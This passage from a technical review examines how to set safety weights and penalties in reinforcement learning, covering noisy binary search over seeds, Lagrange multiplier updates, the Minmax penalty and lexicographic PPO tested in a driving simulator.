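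Even repeating a run can change the result a great deal. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) compared five pairs of reruns and found differences in return of up to 47%. In four of the pairs, the costs differed more than twofold at some point in training.

Spoor and colleagues chose a weight to meet a cost limit of 10 for a robot that moves between goals. Over ten seeds, the average cost was 8.49, with a standard deviation of 4.84. If the costs roughly follow a bell curve, more than a third of runs at that weight would exceed the limit. They tested two limits on each of four navigation tasks, and the average cost exceeded the limit in four of the eight cases, even though they had picked each weight for its limit. They measured these costs over the last 5% of training, so tests of the finished policies might give somewhat different numbers.

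Some safety verdicts are much more stable. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studied agents that learn from a fixed set of recorded data, and none of its verdicts changed when the number of seeds rose from three to six. The costs were far below the limit, though, which makes a verdict easy to reach. For one simulated drone with a limit of 1, the average cost was 0.23 with three seeds and 0.02 with six. Costs cannot be negative, so if the six runs had included the original three, their average would have been at least 0.11. The original seeds must have given different results when they were run again.

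### Repeating each trial

Suppose a search has seven trials, and each is wrong 5% of the time. The chance that all seven are right is $0.95^7$, or about 70%. If the designer trains three seeds at each weight and uses the majority result, a trial is wrong only when at least two of its runs are, which happens 0.7% of the time. The chance that all seven trials are right rises to about 95%, but the number of runs triples from seven to 21. Training the third seed only when the first two disagree gives the same results and reduces the average to about 15 runs.

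Voting helps less when single runs are less reliable. If 38% of runs at a sufficient weight fail, as the figures from Spoor and colleagues suggest for their goal task, a majority vote of three runs is still wrong 32% of the time. If more than half of the runs fail, the vote is wrong more often than a single run.

The result also depends on which runs the designer repeats. Discarding a run because the agent never learned the task is reasonable, as long as the same rule applies at every weight. Repeating only the runs that fail the safety test biases the search toward small weights. If an insufficient weight has a 5% chance of passing by luck, three attempts raise that chance to 14%. A cautious designer can instead require all three seeds to pass. Lucky passes then become very rare, but a sufficient weight fails 14% of the time, so the search tends to return a larger weight than necessary.

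All of this assumes that the runs fail independently, which may not be true. In the driving experiment by Mayoral-Macau and colleagues, all three agents trained at the same weight drove too slowly to reach the destination. If a flaw in the reward or a badly chosen learning setting affects every run, training with more seeds will only repeat the failure.

### Searches designed for wrong answers

A method from information theory works better than voting. *Deterministic and Probabilistic Binary Search in Graphs* (2015) attributes it to Horstein and describes a search that never discards any part of the range. The search keeps a probability for every position of the threshold and always tests the median, the point with half the probability on each side. After each answer, it raises the probability of the positions that fit the answer and lowers the rest. The expected error falls exponentially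 with the number of tests.

Suppose the threshold is 20, every position from 0 to 100 is equally likely at first, and trials are wrong 5% of the time. The first trial, at 50, fails by mistake. Ordinary binary search then searches only above 50 and returns a weight just over 50. Horstein's method still assigns a 5% probability to the threshold being below 50, and runs the next trial at 73.7. That trial passes, as do those at 61.2, 54.7 and 51.2. These four passes raise the probability that the threshold is below 50 to 65%, so the sixth trial is at 38.4.

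*Noisy Sorting Capacity* (2022) gives the number of tests that such searches need. To find the right one of $n$ intervals when each test is wrong with probability $p$, the expected number is about

$$\frac{\log_2 n}{1 - H(p)}, \qquad H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

The denominator is the information in one answer, measured in bits. A test that is never wrong provides one bit, and a test that is wrong 5% of the time provides 0.71. For the 200 intervals between 0 and 100, the formula gives about 11 runs at an error rate of 5%, 27 at 20% and 260 at 40%. The result is exact only for very large $n$, so these figures are rough. Even so, 11 runs at a 5% error rate is well below the 24 needed for eight trials with three seeds each.

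Real error rates vary with the weight. Nearly every run gives the right answer far from the threshold, but the result may be little better than a coin toss close to it. *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (2023) studies a model closer to this, in which the chance of a positive answer rises along the range and the goal is to find the point where it crosses a chosen level. A designer could use this model to define a sufficient weight for an imperfect learner, for instance as one at which 90% of training runs produce a safe policy.

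Checking that standard can take a great many training runs. If 85% of runs are safe at every weight below the crossing point and 95% above it, the paper's formula gives about 360 runs for 200 intervals. This is a worst case, because the proportion of safe runs normally falls further as the weight gets smaller, so most of the range is easy to rule out. Still, a few seeds are not enough to tell 85% from 95% at any one weight.

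### How many test episodes a verdict needs

A policy with no unsafe episodes in a test may still be unsafe occasionally. If the true rate of unsafe episodes is $p$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ episodes is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives $p \approx 3/n$, the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate. To show with this confidence that a policy is unsafe in at most 0.1% of episodes, the designer needs about 3,000 episodes without a failure. If one episode is unsafe, the designer needs about 4,700 in total.

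In the 2024 gathering game, Mayoral-Macau and colleagues saw no unethical acts in 1,000 simulations, which limits the rate to about 0.3%. The driving experiment tested each policy over 100 episodes, so a policy that never crashed in testing could still have a crash rate of up to 3%. The researchers also removed all randomness from the road and its obstacles, so the result doesn't show how the policies would perform in other traffic or on other roads.

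In a simulator, testing adds little computation to the search. In the gathering game, 3,000 test episodes take 1.5 million steps, compared with 40 million for one of the 2024 training runs. On a real robot, 3,000 episodes of ten minutes each would take 500 hours.

The designer can save most of that time by stopping a test at the first unsafe episode. A policy that is unsafe in 5% of episodes has a 95% chance of producing an unsafe one within the first 60. The designer can then use short tests during the search and run the full 3,000 episodes only for the policy at the final weight. If that policy fails, the designer has to search again among larger weights.

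A long test covers only the policy tested, but outsiders may train their own agents in the finished environment. The same formula applies to those agents, with each training run counted as one episode. Showing that at most 10% of training runs produce an unsafe policy takes 29 runs without a failure, several times as many as the binary search needs. Three runs without a failure rule out only failure rates above 63%.

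### Parallel runs

Binary search has to wait for each result before it can choose the next weight. With several machines, the designer can try several weights at once. If $m$ weights divide the bracket evenly, each round makes it $m+1$ times narrower. These are the numbers for a range of 0 to 100 and a tolerance of 0.5:

| Weights tried at once | Rounds | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 |
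| 3 | 4 | 12 |
| 7 | 3 | 21 |
| 15 | 2 | 30 |
| 200 | 1 | 200 |

Testing a different weight on each of three machines halves the waiting time but takes 50% more computation. The designer could instead use the machines to train three seeds at each weight, which takes all eight rounds but catches more errors. Testing different weights also catches some errors. If a weight of 25 passes and a weight of 50 fails, at least one result is wrong.

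Faster simulation may help more than either. The tasks by Tomilin and colleagues run thousands of simulated robots at once on a single graphics processor. On one task, an ordinary learning run of 500 million steps took 13 minutes. Eight trials with three seeds each, or 24 runs, would therefore take just over five hours. Tomilin and colleagues measured 3,000 to 20,000 steps per second for an older set of tasks that runs on ordinary processors. At that speed, simulating the same 24 runs one after another would take between one and seven weeks.

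### Warm starts

Each trial normally begins with a network of random values. A warm start begins with a network already trained at another weight, in the hope that it needs less training. Mossalam, Assael and colleagues (2016), in *Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used the network trained at the nearest weight tried so far, and either copied all of it or reset its last layer to random values.

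In a version of the submarine treasure game, networks trained from scratch had the largest errors after a fixed amount of training. When the whole network was copied, the error grew considerably if the copied policy was already the best one for the new weight. Resetting the last layer reduced this problem. Mossalam and colleagues compared accuracy after equal training, so their results do not show how much training a warm start saves. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (Lautenbacher, Rajaei and colleagues, 2025) uses an algorithm with the same options but does not report this saving either. The researchers fixed the maximum number of runs, which let them estimate the training effort in advance.

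Warm starts are difficult to use when searching for a safety threshold. Mossalam and colleagues relied on the observation that nearby weights usually have similar best policies, but at the threshold the best policy changes abruptly from unsafe to safe. The midpoint of a bracket is also equally far from both ends, so there is no nearest network to copy. Because the agent could keep the behavior it had already learned, starting from the unsafe end could make a sufficient weight fail, and starting from the safe end could make an insufficient weight pass.

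Tomilin and colleagues found signs of the first problem. They trained agents without regard for safety, then continued with safe learning methods for half the usual number of steps. This helped on only one of four tasks. On a task with a robot arm, all but one of the methods finished over the cost limit. A designer who uses warm starts during the search should therefore train from scratch at the final weight before accepting it.

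### More objectives and new environments

In a grid search, the number of training runs grows quickly with the number of weights. At 200 values per weight, two safety objectives require 40,000 runs and three require eight million. *LPPG-RL*, a 2026 paper on ranked objectives by Qiu, Wang and colleagues, argues that such searches need repeated training and still do not guarantee that the agent follows the ranking.

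Ranking the objectives allows a search with fewer training runs. For a car that puts safety first and comfort second, the designer can fix a very large safety weight and use binary search to find the comfort weight. With that comfort weight fixed, a second binary search finds the safety weight. At eight trials each, the two searches take 16 runs, and every further objective adds eight. However, the first search requires training at a very large safety weight, where neural networks may learn poorly. Longer searches are also more likely to include an error. If each trial is wrong 5% of the time, all 16 are right in only 44% of searches.

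The search and its training runs have to be repeated when the environment changes. Spoor and colleagues found that the best weight depended heavily on the task, even among standard tasks from the same collection. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues had some success reusing the weight from their driving task on a harder stretch of road, but that test doesn't show whether a smaller weight would have been enough.

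A new search can at least start from an old weight. If that weight passes and a slightly smaller one fails, the search takes only two runs. The saving is smaller when the threshold has moved further. For the gathering game with four efficient agents, Mayoral-Macau and colleagues could have started from 2.5, the weight they found with two, and halved it until a trial failed. That search would have reached the same answer in five runs instead of six.

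## Adjusting the weight or penalty during a single training run

Binary search takes many training runs because each agent learns at one fixed weight. An algorithm can instead change the weight while the agent learns, raising it when the agent does too much harm and lowering it when the agent is safer than it needs to be. If this works, a single run produces both a policy and a weight.

### The multiplier update

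The usual method applies to problems with a safety limit, and its weight is the Lagrange multiplier attached to that limit. Let $T_\pi$ be the task return of the current policy, $c_\pi$ its expected cost and $d$ the limit. At a given weight $w$, the agent tries to maximise

$$T_\pi - w\,(c_\pi - d)$$

This is the scalarised return plus the constant $wd$, which doesn't affect the ranking. The algorithm regularly estimates the expected cost from recent episodes and updates the weight:

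$$w \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\; w + \eta\,(c_\pi - d)\bigr)$$

The step size $\eta$ sets how strongly the weight reacts. The maximum keeps the weight from going negative, which would reward harm.

In the example of the car behind the cyclist, the limit is 1, the starting weight is 0 and the step size is 0.3. We assume for now that the car finds its best policy before every update.

| Update | Weight | Best policy | Expected cost | Change in weight |
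|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Overtakes at speed | 6 | +1.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | Overtakes slowly | 2 | +0.3 |
| 3 | 1.8 | Overtakes slowly | 2 | +0.3 |
| 4 | 2.1 | Waits for a gap | 0.5 | −0.15 |
| 5 | 1.95 | Overtakes slowly | 2 | +0.3 |
| 6 | 2.25 | Waits for a gap | 0.5 | −0.15 |
| 7 | 2.1 | Waits for a gap | 0.5 | −0.15 |

The weight then returns to 1.95, and the last three rows repeat indefinitely, with the weight staying close to the threshold of 2. In each cycle the car overtakes slowly once and waits twice, so its average cost is exactly 1 and its average task return is 6, the best that any mixture of policies can earn within the limit. But the designer receives whichever policy the car has when training stops. One time in three, that policy is slow overtaking, whose cost is twice the limit.

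### Why one run can replace many

If the car had to find its best policy before each update, seven updates would take seven training runs. Chen, Dong and Wang (2021) report in *A Primal-Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes* that earlier methods worked this way, and they prove that a single improvement to the policy between updates is enough. After $T$ updates the remaining error is at most proportional to $\log(T)/\sqrt{T}$, almost the same rate as for methods that solve the whole problem every time. Each update takes little computation, but a hundred times as many updates reduce the bound only about sevenfold.

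The policy has to learn faster than the weight changes. Otherwise the weight responds to the costs of a policy that has not yet adapted to the previous change, and it overshoots. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018), which presents an early deep-learning version of the method, makes this a formal condition. Both step sizes must shrink towards zero, and the weight's must shrink faster. For example, the policy's step size at update $k$ could be $1/k^{0.6}$ and the weight's $1/k$. By update 10,000, the policy's step size is about 40 times the weight's.

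The algorithm trains an "actor" network, which chooses actions, and a "critic" network, which estimates future reward and learns fastest. At every step it subtracts $w$ times that step's cost from the task reward, so an ordinary critic can learn from the result. But it updates $w$ using the quantity the designer wants to limit, which a critic may not be able to learn directly, such as the average torque over an episode.

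Tessler and colleagues proved that the process settles on a policy within the limit. They assumed that an agent making small policy changes only to reduce its cost can never get stuck above the limit. The proof doesn't guarantee that the final policy has the highest possible task return.

They tested the algorithm on six simulated robots. Each robot had to keep its average motor torque below 25% to prolong motor life. They also trained each robot at four fixed weights: 0, 0.00001, 0.1 and 100. The last column below shows which fixed weight gave the highest reward while meeting the limit.

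| Robot | Adjusted weight: torque | Adjusted weight: return | Best fixed weight within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 24% | 72.7 | 100 (torque 2.4%, return 11.7) |
| Walker | 25.2% | 591.6 | 0 (torque 24.6%, return 3364.1) |
| Hopper | 26% | 1138.5 | 0.1 (torque 15.7%, return 865.9) |
| Humanoid | 24.3% | 606.1 | none |
| Half-cheetah | 26.7% | 1547.1 | 0.1 (torque 13.9%, return −0.4) |
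| Ant | 15.2% | 1031.5 | 0.1 (torque 16.6%, return 1012.2) |

No fixed weight suited every robot. A weight of 0.1 worked well for the ant, left the swimmer above the limit and stopped the half-cheetah from earning any reward. With the adjusted weight, three of the six robots finished at or below the limit, and the other three exceeded it by no more than two percentage points.

The fixed weights are a weak comparison because none of them fall between 0.00001 and 0.1, a 10,000-fold range. The half-cheetah's torque was 40.8% at the lower weight and 13.9% at the higher, so a binary search between them might well have found a good policy. The results show that a single run with an adjusted weight usually does better than four guessed fixed weights.

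The walker did much worse with an adjusted weight. Trained without any penalty, it met the limit and earned more than five times as much reward, so the right weight was zero. Perhaps its torque was too high early in training, and the rising weight pushed it into a poor way of walking that it never unlearned. Imperfect learning can also badly disrupt a search over fixed weights. The humanoid's torque was highest, at 30.5%, under the largest penalty.

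### Starting weights and step sizes

Adjusting the weight replaces one setting with two, the starting weight and the step size. In the car example, with a step size of 0.01, the weight takes about 160 updates to rise from 0 to 2, and the car exceeds its limit throughout. With a step size of 3, the first update raises the weight to 15, and the car stays far behind the cyclist for the next three updates. The weight eventually cycles through 4.5, 3 and 1.5.

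A starting weight that is too high also causes delay. The car's cost can be 5 above the limit but at most 1 below it, because it can't be negative, so the weight falls more slowly than it rises. With the original step size of 0.3, the weight takes about 350 updates to fall from 100 to 2. For most of that time the car earns a task return of 1 when it could safely average 6.

A designer may need repeated runs to find a good starting weight and step size. Trying three starting weights with each of three step sizes takes nine runs, more than the seven that Mayoral-Macau and colleagues needed for their binary search and reference policy. Khairy and colleagues also found sensitivity to both settings in their grid world. Adjusting the weight during training saves runs when the settings carry over from one task to the next, or when the designer would otherwise search again for every new limit.

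A designer who wants to publish the final weight for others to use also needs to choose it carefully. In the first example, the weights in the repeating cycle average 2.1, just above the threshold, but they average 3 with a step size of 3. Training an agent from scratch at the chosen weight would show whether the weight is large enough.

With a limit of zero, the weight can rise but never fall. If it started at 0 with a step size of 0.3 and the car learned perfectly, the weight would reach 8.1 after 40 updates. The car would then switch to staying far behind, and the weight would stop rising. In this special case, the method finds a weight just above the threshold of 8 in one run, with no cycling. But an agent that is still exploring makes mistakes. If one journey in a hundred includes a random manoeuvre with a cost of 6, the average cost never falls below 0.06, and the weight keeps rising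 by at least 0.018 at every update, however good the policy is.

According to *SB-TRPO* (2025), any cost above zero is a catastrophic failure in many applications, such as robots working near people, so policies must avoid violations entirely. A positive limit on expected cost still allows some violations, and the paper argues that multiplier methods struggle to eliminate them.

### Making the last policy safe

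In the car's cycle, the policies met the limit on average, but one of them exceeded it. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* that most of the theory of these methods has the same gap between the average and the individual policy. The usual guarantees apply to a mixture, which requires the designer to store every policy from the run and pick one at random each time the agent acts. Storing them takes a lot of memory, and any one of them may be far over the limit. In practice, designers keep only the last policy, which these guarantees don't cover.

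Their remedy adds a second penalty that grows with the square of the violation. The weight that the agent faces then depends on its own current cost:

$$w + \beta\,(c_\pi - d)$$

The algorithm replaces negative values with zero. The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the extra penalty. After each round of learning, $w$ rises by $\beta/2$ times the violation.

For the car, this removes the cycle. At a plain weight of 2, slow overtaking, waiting and every mixture of them have the same score. With the extra penalty, a mixture that overtakes too often faces a higher weight and one that waits too often faces a lower one, so only the mixture with a cost of exactly 1 is best. With $\beta = 1$ and a starting weight of 0, successive rounds go like this:

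| Round | Weight $w$ | Share of journeys with slow overtaking | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 2 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 100% | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 100% | 2 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 67% | 1.5 |
| 5 | 1.75 | 50% | 1.25 |
| 6 | 1.875 | 42% | 1.125 |

On the remaining journeys the car waits for a gap. The excess cost now halves in every round, and the share of slow overtaking approaches one third. The last policy is always the best so far, but it approaches the limit from above, so it is still slightly over whenever training stops. A designer who can't accept that would have to set the limit a little lower.

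Lu and colleagues proved that the last policy comes within $\varepsilon$ of both the best return and the limit. For agents that store their policy in a table, the proof needs every state to have some chance of being the starting state. The proof also covers policies that score each action by a weighted sum of given features, if those features can represent each ideal update almost exactly. The researchers say the main limitation of their result is its strong dependence on these two conditions. The number of policy-gradient calculations grows with $1/\varepsilon^6$, so ten times more accuracy could take a million times as many. Some earlier methods for tables have much better bounds, including a method by Ying and colleagues whose bound grows with $1/\varepsilon^2$.

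No proof covers neural networks. In a small grid world with a cliff, an ordinary multiplier method kept oscillating, while the new method settled smoothly. The new method did only about as well as PPO-Lagrangian, another ordinary multiplier method, when the agents used features instead of a table. On simulated robots with neural networks, it did about as well as both PPO-Lagrangian and constrained policy optimisation (CPO), another standard method. The practical gain over existing methods is therefore still unclear. The choice of $\beta$ also matters because a very large value makes the learning problem hard to solve. In one comparison on the cliff task, the researchers used grid search to choose the settings for every method, including their own.

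### Staying within the limit during learning

An agent that learns on a real road or in a real factory does harm during training too, and if the multiplier starts too low, that harm continues until the multiplier has risen. Two recent methods control how the policy itself changes. *Embedding Safety into RL* (Milosevic, 2025) modifies trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which keeps each new policy close to the previous one, so that the region of permitted changes contains only safe policies. In theory this guarantees safety throughout training. In experiments it led to fewer violations, with competitive returns. *SafeMPO* (Mattick, Seuß and Mutschler, 2026) improves an unsafe policy's safety in small steps instead of moving it to the nearest policy within the limit.

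Li, Shu and colleagues (2026) gave a stronger guarantee in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. They proved that, with high probability, no policy their agent runs during learning breaks a safety limit. The agent doesn't know how its environment behaves or what each action costs. It estimates reward optimistically, which encourages it to explore, and cost pessimistically. It runs only policies that meet the limit even on the pessimistic estimate.

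The agent must start with a policy known to stay strictly below the limit, and it needs that policy's costs. For a self-driving car, the researchers suggest a cautious controller with fixed rules and strict speed limits. The margin below the limit leaves room to explore. For example, if staying far behind is known to have zero cost and every manoeuvre is known to have an expected cost of at most 6, the car can try a new manoeuvre on one journey in ten. Its expected cost is then at most 0.6, within the limit of 1.

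The shortfall in performance shrinks as $1/\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ episodes. If the designer knows a safe policy but not its costs, the agent can estimate them cautiously and still avoid all violations. If the designer knows no safe policy, the agent has to find one first, and its total violation stays below a fixed amount however long it trains.

The guarantee applies to problems with finitely many states and actions. "Zero violation" here means that each policy's expected cost is within the limit, so a single journey can still exceed it. The method also can't handle a limit of zero, so it doesn't suit designers who want no harm at all. It requires a policy whose expected cost is strictly below the limit, which is impossible at zero because costs are never negative.

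### The Minmax penalty

Nangue Tasse and colleagues do not use a limit. In 2023, they proposed a formula that uses two properties of the environment to calculate the Minmax penalty, the smallest penalty for entering unsafe states that works for every task.

The diameter, $D$, is the largest expected number of steps an episode can take, over all starting states and all policies that eventually finish it.

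The controllability, $C$, measures how much the agent's choices affect its safety. For any two policies, there is a state from which their chances of a safe ending differ most. $C$ is the smallest of these largest differences over all pairs of policies. As written, this definition would make $C$ zero whenever two different policies are equally safe, so the calculation has to leave out such pairs, as the researchers do in their own example. In an environment without randomness, every remaining difference is 1, so $C$ is 1. As chance plays a larger part, $C$ falls towards zero.

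With task rewards between $R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$, the formula for the reward on entering an unsafe state is

$$\bar{R} = \min\left\{R_{\min},\; (R_{\min} - R_{\max})\,\frac{D}{C}\right\}$$

The reasoning is similar to that behind the threshold formula. If zero lies within the range of rewards, two policies' task returns can differ by at most $(R_{\max} - R_{\min})D$. From at least one starting state, the less safe policy's probability of ending in an unsafe state is higher by at least $C$. A penalty larger than $(R_{\max} - R_{\min})D/C$ therefore outweighs any gain in task return from choosing the less safe policy.

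The paper illustrates this with a chain of four states. The agent starts at $s_0$. The unsafe state $s_1$ is one step away, and the goal $s_3$ is two steps away, through $s_2$. Every step has a reward of −1. At $s_0$, one action leads towards $s_2$ and the other towards $s_1$. Each goes to the wrong state with probability $p$, and the agent fails to move on from $s_2$ with the same probability.

With $p = 0$, the safe route earns −2. If entering $s_1$ has the ordinary reward of −1, the agent ends the episode there. At a reward of −2 the two routes tie, and below −2 the agent goes to the goal. The formula gives the same threshold. The longest episode takes two steps, so $D = 2$, and the controllability is 1, which gives $(-1 - 0) \times 2/1 = -2$.

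### Is the penalty the smallest possible?

The 2023 paper claims more than this. Its main theorem is that, whatever the task rewards are, any penalty above the formula's value makes the optimal policy safe and any smaller penalty makes it unsafe. The first part is useful to a designer, but the second is false, even in the chain.

Suppose $p = 0$ and the step into $s_2$ has a reward of −1, but the step to the goal has a reward of 0. The rewards still lie between −1 and 0, so the formula still gives a penalty of 2. But the safe route now earns −1, and a penalty of 1.5 is enough to make the agent take it. The formula therefore describes the worst case at most.

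With randomness, the formula overstates the penalty needed even in the worst case. When $p$ is below 0.5, the diameter of the chain is 2 and the controllability is $1 - 2p$, so the formula gives a penalty of $2/(1-2p)$. With the original rewards, the agent prefers the safer action once the penalty exceeds $1 + 1/(1-p)$. In the hardest case within the same range of rewards, the safer action's step to $s_2$ has a reward of $-1$ and the riskier action's step there has a reward of 0. The penalty must then exceed $(1-p)/(1-2p) + 1/(1-p)$.

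| Chance of going wrong, $p$ | Penalty from the formula | Threshold with the original rewards | Threshold with the hardest rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 2.11 | 2.24 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 2.33 | 2.83 |
| 0.45 | 20 | 2.82 | 7.32 |

The formula overshoots because it combines the largest possible difference in task return with the smallest possible difference in risk, and there may be no pair of policies with both. It also overshoots in the researchers' own chart, where a penalty of $1/C$, about half the formula's value, still produced safe policies when $p$ was close to 0.5.

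Nangue Tasse and colleagues have since corrected the claim. In a 2024 poster, they use diameter and controllability only to bound the Minmax penalty. They also prove that estimating it accurately is NP-hard, so no known method can do so efficiently in every environment.

Even an exact value would usually be larger than the threshold weight for a single task, because it has to cover every task with rewards in the given range. Such a value suits a robot that will do many tasks in the same building. A designer with only one task could use it as the upper limit of a search. The simple bound in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* could serve the same purpose, but it assumes that a careful agent can avoid unsafe states with certainty. The Minmax penalty also covers environments where some risk is unavoidable.

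### Learning the penalty from value estimates

Calculating the diameter and the controllability would mean examining every policy from every state. The practical algorithm avoids this by using numbers that most learning algorithms already produce, their estimates of how much future reward to expect from each state. It works as follows:

1. Keep a record of the lowest and highest reward so far, and of the lowest and highest value estimate so far. All four start at zero, and the value records also take in the extreme rewards.
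2. After every step, update these records and set the penalty to the highest value minus the lowest value, or to the size of the lowest reward if that is larger.
3. Whenever the agent enters an unsafe state, replace its reward with minus this penalty, and learn from the result as usual.

The algorithm uses the gap between the highest and lowest values in place of the reward range multiplied by the diameter. It also treats controllability as 1, which is correct only when the environment has no randomness. In a noisy environment, the agent sometimes enters unsafe states by accident, which lowers the values of nearby states and increases the penalty.

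The same feedback corrects a penalty that is too small. If the agent still prefers an unsafe state to the safe alternative, the value of its current state falls to minus the penalty. That becomes the new lowest value on record, and the penalty increases by the highest value on record. This repeats until the agent prefers the safe action.

The correction fails if no state has a value above zero, as in the chain with $p = 0$. If an agent learns there by Q-learning with all estimates starting at zero, its lowest reward is −1, its highest value is 0 and its penalty is 1. Entering the unsafe state then gives a return of −1, and the safe route gives −2. Q-learning values a state by its best action, so the starting state has a value of −1 and the safe route's return of −2 is never recorded. The penalty stays at 1, half of what the agent needs, and the agent always heads for the unsafe state.

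A reward for reaching the goal solves this. If that reward were 3, $s_2$ would have a value of 2, the penalty would rise to 3 and the safe route would yield 1. The researchers' lava and robot tasks both reward the agent for reaching its goal. A designer whose task only penalises delay should add such a reward, or a minimum penalty, before using the algorithm.

### Tests against other methods

In the lava grid, the agent received 1 for reaching its goal and −0.1 for every step. Each move it chose had a 25% chance of being replaced by a random one. Nangue Tasse and colleagues found that the learned penalty gave a good trade-off between avoiding the lava and learning quickly. Without random moves, a relatively small learned penalty kept the agent consistently safe. When random moves were more frequent, the agent learned a larger penalty but still fell in more often, because it started right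 beside the lava.

A harder test used Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks. A simple robot that sensed its distance to surrounding objects had to reach a goal among obstacles. The researchers changed the standard task so that any collision ended the episode with a reward of −1. They trained TRPO with the learned penalty and compared it with plain TRPO, TRPO with a Lagrange multiplier, and CPO, using ten runs for each method. The last two methods have a safety limit, which the researchers set to zero, the best setting they found.

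The other three methods learned to collect reward quickly on risky routes, and often crashed. TRPO with the learned penalty crashed far less but also earned less reward, because the robot is rewarded for moving towards the goal and a safe route includes detours. In five runs of a simpler task with one large obstacle, random disturbances had little effect on its crash rate.

These results are good evidence that the learned penalty can prevent crashes where a multiplier with a limit of zero does not. They are weaker evidence that learning the penalty works better than fixing it at a large value. Plain TRPO received a penalty of only 1 for a crash, and the main comparison didn't include TRPO with a larger fixed penalty, which might have done as well.

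*An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026) describes the penalty as the difference between the agent's highest and lowest value estimates. The method works with any learning algorithm that estimates values. Its clearest advantage over a Lagrange multiplier is that it adds no settings for the designer to tune, whereas a multiplier needs a starting weight, a step size and a limit.

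The algorithm gives every unsafe state the same penalty, so an agent has as much reason to avoid breaking a vase as to avoid hitting a baby. Nangue Tasse and colleagues suggest scaling the penalty by how serious the harm is. The designer would then have to choose a weight for each kind of harm.

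## Taking the weight from one run that puts safety first

A multiplier method needs a safety limit, and a designer who wants the safest possible policy often doesn't know what limit to set. With lexicographic learning, the designer only ranks the objectives, and the agent discovers during training how much safety it can achieve. One lexicographic algorithm adds its objectives together with coefficients that change as the agent learns. In their driving paper, Mayoral-Macau and colleagues proposed using the final coefficients as the safety weight, so that a single training run would replace the search.

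### Lexicographic PPO

*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) extends proximal policy optimisation (PPO) to ranked objectives. The resulting algorithm, lexicographic PPO (LPPO), has a separate objective for each reward, here $K_S$ for safety and $K_T$ for the task. Programs usually minimise losses, which are the same objectives with the sign reversed.

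The agent could learn in two stages. It would first raise $K_S$ as far as possible, to some level $k$, and then raise $K_T$ on condition that

$$K_S \ge k - \tau$$

The tolerance $\tau$ leaves the agent some room to change its policy, and it shrinks towards zero during training. A multiplier $\lambda$ enforces the condition, as with a safety limit, and rises when safety falls more than $\tau$ below the level already reached:

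$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(k - \tau - K_S)\bigr)$$

Two separate stages would be slow, so LPPO runs them together, with a faster learning rate $\beta_S$ for safety and a slower one $\beta_T$ for the task. Each step then increases the sum $c_S K_S + c_T K_T$, where

$$c_S = \beta_S + \lambda\,\beta_T, \qquad c_T = \beta_T$$

With $\beta_S = 1$, $\beta_T = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 4$, the coefficients are 3 for safety and 0.5 for the task, so safety counts six times as much as the task. In general, the ratio is $\beta_S/\beta_T + \lambda$.

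Skalse and colleagues proved that if PPO finds the best policy for a single objective, LPPO finds the lexicographically best one, apart from errors due to the limits of the networks. The result applies to the final policy, and the agent may behave unsafely during training.

Skalse and colleagues tested LPPO on three tasks, with ten runs each, against methods that work with limits. On a task of balancing a pole on a cart, LPPO was quite safe but earned less reward than most of the other safe methods, although the task allows high reward without leaving the safe region. On a grid with unsafe squares, it was about as safe as two of its rivals and earned more. At a busy road intersection, the agents trained with each method collided about as often as an agent acting at random, yet they still learned to earn more task reward. The researchers describe this as failing gracefully, but it is a hazard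 for a designer who puts safety first, because a run in which the agent never learned to be safe still ends with a policy and a set of coefficients.

### From coefficients to a reward

The method that uses these coefficients is called Safety Embedding, and it has three steps:

1. Train an agent with LPPO, ranking safety above the task, and record the coefficients.
2. Take the coefficients from the end of training as reward weights.
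3. Build an environment with the single reward $c_T R_{\text{task}} + c_S R_{\text{safety}}$.

Mayoral-Macau and colleagues fix $c_T$ at 1, so the safety weight is simply $c_S$.

In the gathering game, Safety Embedding takes one training run and approximate embedding takes seven. This comparison slightly favors Safety Embedding, because approximate embedding has already trained an agent at the weight it returns and Safety Embedding has not. Adding a run to check the weight brings Safety Embedding's total to two.

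The researchers call their paper a work-in-progress report. No later version seems to have appeared by December 2026. In the group's 2026 journal article, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues develop the exact method instead.

### The driving experiments

The tests used the driving simulator MetaDrive with no randomness. At every step the agent chooses two numbers between −1 and 1, one for steering and one for throttle or brakes. It receives 296 measurements, including the distances to cars and cones within 70 metres, its own speed and heading, and directions to the next checkpoint. As far as the researchers know, nobody had before used deep lexicographic learning with continuous actions.

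The task reward has three parts:

- up to 0.2 per step for speed, reached at 80 km/h
- 0.3 for each unit of distance gained towards the next checkpoint
- an arrival bonus of $300\,(1 - 0.9\,t/1100)$, where $t$ is the step of arrival and 1100 is the maximum length of an episode.

The safety reward gives up to 0.125 per step for keeping to the centre of a lane and up to 0.5 for driving in the right-hand lane. It subtracts up to 0.7 per step for driving below 20 km/h, with the full penalty for a stationary car. Colliding or leaving the road subtracts 2000 and ends the episode.

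The researchers trained LPPO three times, with different seeds, for 45 million steps each. The safety coefficient rose during training and settled at about 5.7, with very little spread between runs. They then fixed the weight at 5.7 and trained new agents with ordinary PPO, three on the same road and three on a harder road with an extra lane and obstacle. They tested the policies over 100 episodes.

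| Measure | LPPO, first road | PPO at 5.7, first road | PPO at 5.7, harder road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average speed (km/h) | 20.8 | 7.5 | 33.4 |
| Episodes without a crash | 98.7% | 100% | 98% |
| Episodes reaching the goal | 98.7% | 0% | 98% |
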